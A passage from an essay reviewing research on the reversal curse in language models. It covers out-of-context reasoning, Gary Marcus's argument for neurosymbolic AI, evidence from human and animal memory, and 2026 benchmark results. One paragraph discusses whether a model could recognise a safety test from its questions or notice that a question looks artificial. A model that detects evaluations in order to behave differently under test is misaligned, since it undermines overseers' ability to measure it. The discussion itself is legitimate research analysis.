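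In the 2024 interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the interviewer raised an objection from the researcher Steven Byrnes that the model already knows functions like these, so fine-tuning may only connect a new name to something in its weights. Evans replied that the model had learned quite a wide range of functions, but he agreed that it might represent the new name much as it represents a familiar rule like 3*x* + 1. He mentioned very preliminary evidence for this from a simpler task. If Byrnes is right, the experiment is less impressive as reasoning but easier to reconcile with the reversal curse, because the model only had to learn one new link in the forward direction.

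The models could also match a function to its random name and, in a related experiment on biased coins, choose the coin most likely to land heads. These results look more like true reversals. But the coin question listed all four names, so the model could recall how each named coin behaved and didn't have to produce a name itself.

GPT-3 had reversed facts far better when they were in its prompt than when it had learned them in training. In *Connecting the Dots*, by contrast, GPT-3.5 did better after fine-tuning than with up to 200 examples in its prompt. This shows that learning from training data isn't always less effective than learning from a prompt. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is better in general, because Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks that suited it and didn't let the model reason about the examples.

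### The programme in 2026

By 2026 the evidence for successful out-of-context reasoning had grown. The primer describes GPT-3, the model in the early experiments, as much weaker than recent models at combining facts. Evans recommends starting with posts by Ryan Greenblatt, who found that recent models can combine two or three facts without writing out intermediate steps. He also lists a study in which a model trained to make risky financial choices described itself as "risk-loving", although its training data never mentioned risk.

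The primer contains no such update for the reversal curse. Evans still describes the 2023 paper as having introduced "a fundamental limitation" in the out-of-context reasoning of autoregressive models. "Fundamental" is fair if it refers to ordinary left-to-right training on facts in one order, but it would be too strong as a claim about everything such models can do, since changing the training data removes much of the failure.

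*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from 2025, reports mixed results on more abstract relations. Its method trains only the vectors for new symbols, not the model's existing weights, on statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*. It then tests the model on statements that follow from these. Models mostly did better than chance, but not consistently, on two logical properties and on symmetry, which lets "A equals B" be reversed. Evaluating a statement like *a* < *c* is easier than answering a typical reverse question, because both symbols are already in the prompt.

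Evans's group has also described models failing to learn negations in their training text, in work that Evans lists among his forum posts as *Negation Neglect*. A model that misses the "not" in a sentence could learn the opposite of what the sentence states, whereas the reversal curse leaves a model without a true conclusion that it could have drawn.

### Predicting what a model will infer

Predicting what a model will conclude from its training data therefore requires knowing how the documents word the facts as well as which facts they contain. For example, the second step of the Taylor Swift question goes from the year 1989 to Cela. If a model had only read sentences that start with Cela and end with the year, the reversal curse predicts that it would fail at this step, even though it had learned both facts. Real models don't have this problem, presumably because they have seen many lists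 of laureates by year.

The same reasoning applies to the concern behind *Taken out of context*. If the papers about a safety test always name the test before describing its questions, a model trained on them may not be able to recall the test when given one of the questions. This would offer little protection, because a well-known test appears in many documents, with its name and questions in varying order, and a model might notice that a question looks artificial without recalling where it comes from.

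The reversal curse also doesn't rule out other kinds of hidden inference. Models can still follow links in the direction they learned them, and they can learn a rule from scattered examples and apply it backwards. A model that fails a reverse question may still have learned the fact, as the Tom Cruise example illustrates. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned something dangerous should therefore ask about it in both directions.

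## Gary Marcus's argument about the limits of language models, and the replies

Evans's group treated the reversal curse as one gap among several in what models infer from their training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of large language models, thought it showed much more. In an essay in September 2023, the month the paper came out, Marcus wrote that he wished he had thought of the experiment himself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

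1. Anyone who really understands the world and can relate *a* to *b* should be able to relate *b* to *a*.
2. The training text of a language model must contain billions of examples of symmetrical relationships.
3. Models still fail to reverse a simple fact.
4. They fail because they have no explicit variables, or operations over variables, and so can't extrapolate beyond their training examples.
5. AI therefore needs new mechanisms or a different approach altogether. The new mechanisms might be neurosymbolic, combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

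Marcus compares the failure to a counterexample in mathematics. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 fit the claim that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 refutes it. The comparison works against the claim that language models pick up every simple regularity in their training text. It doesn't support his diagnosis about variables, which is itself a general claim and open to counterexamples.

Others drew weaker conclusions. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log called the result one of the clearest arguments for neurosymbolic AI, "or at least" against the idea that ever-larger language models will solve every problem. The log-probabilities stay flat from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, which supports the second claim well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose reaction The Decoder reported in *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, spoke of "patchy" knowledge and treated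 the reversal curse as a special case of it. Marcus has kept to his general position, and in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) he cites newer papers on reasoning errors and again recommends hybrid systems.

### Two older arguments

Marcus traces the result to a dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, which explains the mind as a network of simple connected units. They pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", and called this link between abilities systematicity. Someone who had only memorised a huge phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, so they concluded that speakers must build sentences from parts. They argued that thought is systematic too, even in animals, and expected that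 few animals could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but be unable to learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

Marcus says that Fodor and Pylyshyn directly anticipated the 2023 paper, but the match is loose. "John loves the girl" can be true when "the girl loves John" is false. Fodor and Pylyshyn were discussing which thoughts a mind can have. GPT-4 can use the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" if someone types it in, but it failed to recall that fact on its own. Fodor and Pylyshyn also exempt vocabulary from their argument, since a person can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". Knowing who directed a film seems closer to vocabulary than to grammar.

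Marcus's own book, *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), contains a better precedent. Its third chapter, *Relations between Variables*, includes a small puzzle in which the inputs 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 each give an identical output. Given 1111, people answer 1111, but some neural networks output 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every training example. Training never required those networks to produce a 1 in that position, just as training on text where "Daphne" comes before "director" never requires a model to predict "Daphne" from "director".

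People solve the puzzle with the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*, where *x* can be anything, including something they haven't seen before. Marcus calls this an operation over variables and contrasts it with looking something up in a table, where the known entries don't help with a new one. Neel Nanda's account of the reversal curse, in which each direction has a separate look-up entry, fits that contrast well.

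Marcus is more careful in the chapter than in the essay. He rejects the claim that multilayer networks cannot represent rules, and argues that some designs have to represent them while others can but need not, depending on how they encode their input. On this view, the reversal curse shows that ordinary training didn't produce the rule, and leaves open whether other training could. Later experiments support this view, since Wang and Sun's transformers and Ma and colleagues' Llama model both learned to reverse many facts that they had been trained on in only one order.

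### Whether the sentences are reversible

Readers of Language Log revived the objection that "is" often doesn't mean "equals". This objection mostly doesn't apply to the invented descriptions, since each identifies one person. One commenter, Thomas Shaw, said that a model that reversed every sentence containing "is" would be just as bad, and that a system that was reasoning should be able to tell which sentences can be reversed. Jeon and colleagues likewise warn against "over-reversal". They define the task as applying the appropriate inverse relation, which may mean changing "mother" to "son" as well as swapping the names.

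Models might then fail because they don't know which relation is the inverse of which. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this using controlled data from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. The paper concludes that the order of the training text causes the failure, and that the models did understand inverse relations. This helps Marcus by ruling out a linguistic explanation for the failure. But it also makes the models a poor example of systems that can't learn rules, because they learned how inverse relations work and still couldn't apply them to stored facts.

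### Human and animal memory

People also recall some things better in one direction. Evans gave the example of the alphabet, which is harder to recite backwards. Marcus replied in a footnote that he wouldn't want a calculator to be slower and less accurate on awkward numbers just because a person would be. That is a fair answer about what to demand of a computer, but his argument starts from the claim that anything that really understands the world can infer "B is A" from "A is B", and the evidence for that claim is mixed.

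The evidence on people mostly supports Marcus. Chartier and Fagot (2022), in *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, review experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which people learned pairs of words in one order. Given the second word, people could recall the first, though psychologists disagreed about whether the backward link was as strong as the forward one. According to one survey, nearly all demonstrations of this kind were flawed because either the training had accidentally included the backward order or the two items had overlapped in time. Navarro and Wasserman (2025) responded to that survey in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*. They removed both flaws, in one experiment leaving a one-second gap between the items, and people still reversed the pairs.

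Other animals do much worse. van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, showed 31 people and two macaques pairs of pictures and speech sounds, always keeping each pair in the same order. After three days, they scanned the subjects' brains while presenting some mismatched pairs. The human brains showed a surprise response to mismatches in either order, but the macaques' brains did so only in the order they had learned. The experiment resembles the log-probability test in the 2023 paper, since both measure whether the right partner is more expected than a wrong one. Two macaques are very few, but van Kerkoerle and colleagues cite similar failures in bees, pigeons and chimpanzees. In one experiment, 20 baboons learned pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy but fell to 54% when the order was reversed, where chance was 50%. They relearned the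 reversed pairs slightly faster than new combinations, so they may have formed a weak association in the reverse direction.

Marcus writes that "we expect even nonverbal cognitive creatures" to reverse a learned association, but many animals apparently don't, so the ability seems less basic than his argument requires. (This doesn't affect the bet about squares and triangles, which was about what animals can learn to distinguish.) However, van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that humans evolved a special capacity for symbols that work in both directions, with a word calling up a thing and vice versa. If they are right, Marcus has good reason to connect reversal with symbols, but a system could fail at reversal and still be fairly intelligent.

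One possible reason for the human advantage is that a person who encounters two things a second apart still has both in mind and may then link them in both directions. Ordinary language model training has no equivalent step, although a model can relate the two items freely when both are in its context window.

### Reversal inside the prompt

Marcus knew that GPT-4 could answer correctly when the fact was in the prompt, because Evans had sent him examples. He described this as "matching a template" and saw it as a problem that the model couldn't apply the abstraction in other contexts.

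GPT-3's success at reversing invented facts in its prompt is harder to dismiss given the argument of Marcus's own book. GPT-3 had to find and copy the name of a person who doesn't exist. Copying is the book's main example of an operation over variables, and the test for having the operation is whether it works on unfamiliar items. GPT-3 passes that test, at least for short prompts, but has difficulty reversing facts stored in its weights. James Betker drew a similar distinction in *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), attributing the reversal curse to the way networks look up knowledge rather than to an inability to reason.

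A symbolic database wouldn't have this problem, because a program can search its records by either column. So Marcus is right that explicit records would help, but this supports giving a language model records to consult, which is a smaller change than replacing it. He noted that Microsoft's Bing, which supplemented its language model in a similar way, did somewhat better on known facts, but he expected it to struggle with invented ones.

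### What the failure costs

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, questioned whether the failure mattered. Any approximate system will depart from some ideal, such as logical consistency. If the departure does no important practical harm, Gwern argued, it may only show that the ideal wasn't very important. Older AI programs built on logic treated "A is B" and "B is A" as equivalent, but people use language models instead because they are more useful.

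The reversal curse does cause some wrong answers in ordinary use. One reader of the 2023 announcement had asked ChatGPT what work won the mathematical physicist Ed Witten a Fields Medal in 1990. It replied that Witten had never won one, yet it included him when asked who won the medal that year. Marcus could also reasonably reply that he cares about the failure as a symptom of poor generalisation, which may do more harm in other tasks. But then the case for a wider weakness has to rest on evidence from outside the reversal curse.

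Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how much reversing a question reduces accuracy in 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One, from the page on the Scottish band Love and Money, is that three former members of Friends Again formed the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The forward question asks for the bassist, whose name comes second in the text, and the reverse question asks for the band. Each question had two wordings, and to pass, a model had to get both right in more than half of eight attempts.

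The researchers first tested whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the Wikipedia text up to the answer and asking it to supply the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could do so for 95–98% of the facts. The table shows the percentage of stored facts that three of the models could recall in each direction. The thinking columns count a fact if the model could recall it with or without thinking, which slightly inflates the scores.

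| Model | Forward | Reverse | Forward, with thinking | Reverse, with thinking | Forward, multiple choice | Reverse, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.9 | 83.0 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 92.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 92.0 |

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. GPT-4.1, which wasn't built to think before answering, gained much less from a prompt to reason step by step. Choosing facts that a model could complete in the forward direction might have biased the comparison, but Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern without that selection.

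By Gwern's standard this effect is modest, and it is smaller than the effect of obscurity. Without thinking, GPT-5 could answer all four questions for 77.8% of its stored facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 52.9% of those from the least-visited fifth. Marcus's claim that models still have trouble with reversal also needs qualifying, since the strongest models in the study answered most of the reverse questions correctly even without thinking.

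However, these models may have seen the facts in both orders during training rather than learned to reverse them. "Forward" in WikiProfile means the order on one Wikipedia page, and other pages may mention Paterson before the band, which would make the supposedly reverse question a forward one. A single document can also supply both orders if it repeats the name after the description. *RECALL* (2025) describes how this repetition lets a model recall the name from the description, and reports that it occurs naturally in pretraining text. When researchers control the order, as Jeon and colleagues did with Qwen-3.5, the failure is still nearly total. If this explanation is correct, the gap in WikiProfile should be widest for facts that only one or two documents mention.

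Some of the reverse questions also contain extra clues. One asks about a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Many films premiered there, so the question has to name the director too, Paola Cortellesi, and a model might identify the film from her name alone.

### Recognising an answer and storing both directions

Calderon and colleagues go further, inferring from the multiple-choice results that models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. They argue that a model without the link from B to A should do badly on reverse questions in any format. But when models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine models they were easier. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a later summary of the work, Calderon and Yona (2026) state outright that the reversal curse "is a recall problem."

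The inference doesn't follow, because the options let a model use the forward link. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again can take "Love and Money" from the list, recall who formed that band, and find that the names match, without having to recall the band from Paterson's name. Forward multiple-choice questions rely on the same link, so forward and reverse questions should be about equally hard in this format, and they roughly were. The options also affect the results in other ways. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on forward questions with four options than with none, and one of the wrong options for the Paterson question is Friends Again, which the question itself rules out.

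Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. They fine-tuned six chat models on invented people like Daphne Barrington and Uriah Hawthorne, then asked for the name that went with a description:

| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

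Models trained on sentences that put the name first could hardly ever produce the name, but usually picked it correctly from a list of options. Models trained on sentences that put the description first could produce the name, but did no better than chance at choosing it from a list. If models stored the fact in both directions, or stored a loose association between name and description, the list should have helped in both cases.

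The models' written reasoning suggests why this happened. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually started with a name, even when the question had supplied a description. This works if the model has learned to go from names to descriptions. If it has learned to go from descriptions to names, it has no such fact to recall and may invent one. One model chose the wrong man from the list and confidently credited him with Hawthorne's symphony. Lin and colleagues take the success of the name-first models as evidence that they understood the two orders to be equivalent, but a model could also succeed by going from each listed name to its description.

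Thinking could work the same way without a list. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could propose famous actors, recall each one's mother, and stop at Tom Cruise. Calderon and colleagues think it more likely that thinking helps a model reach an answer it has already stored. They point out that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the thinking models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those they hadn't stored. But they tested for storage in the forward direction, and checking candidates also requires a stored forward link, so both explanations predict this result. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found evidence of separate entries, even in models that reverse successfully, which is another reason to doubt that one stored fact serves both directions.

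A better test would train a thinking model on invented facts in one order only and vary how easily it could guess the right name. If the reverse link is in the weights, thinking should help even when the name is hard to guess. If the model is instead guessing names and checking them, thinking should help with Tom Cruise but not with an obscure person whose name nothing in the question suggests.
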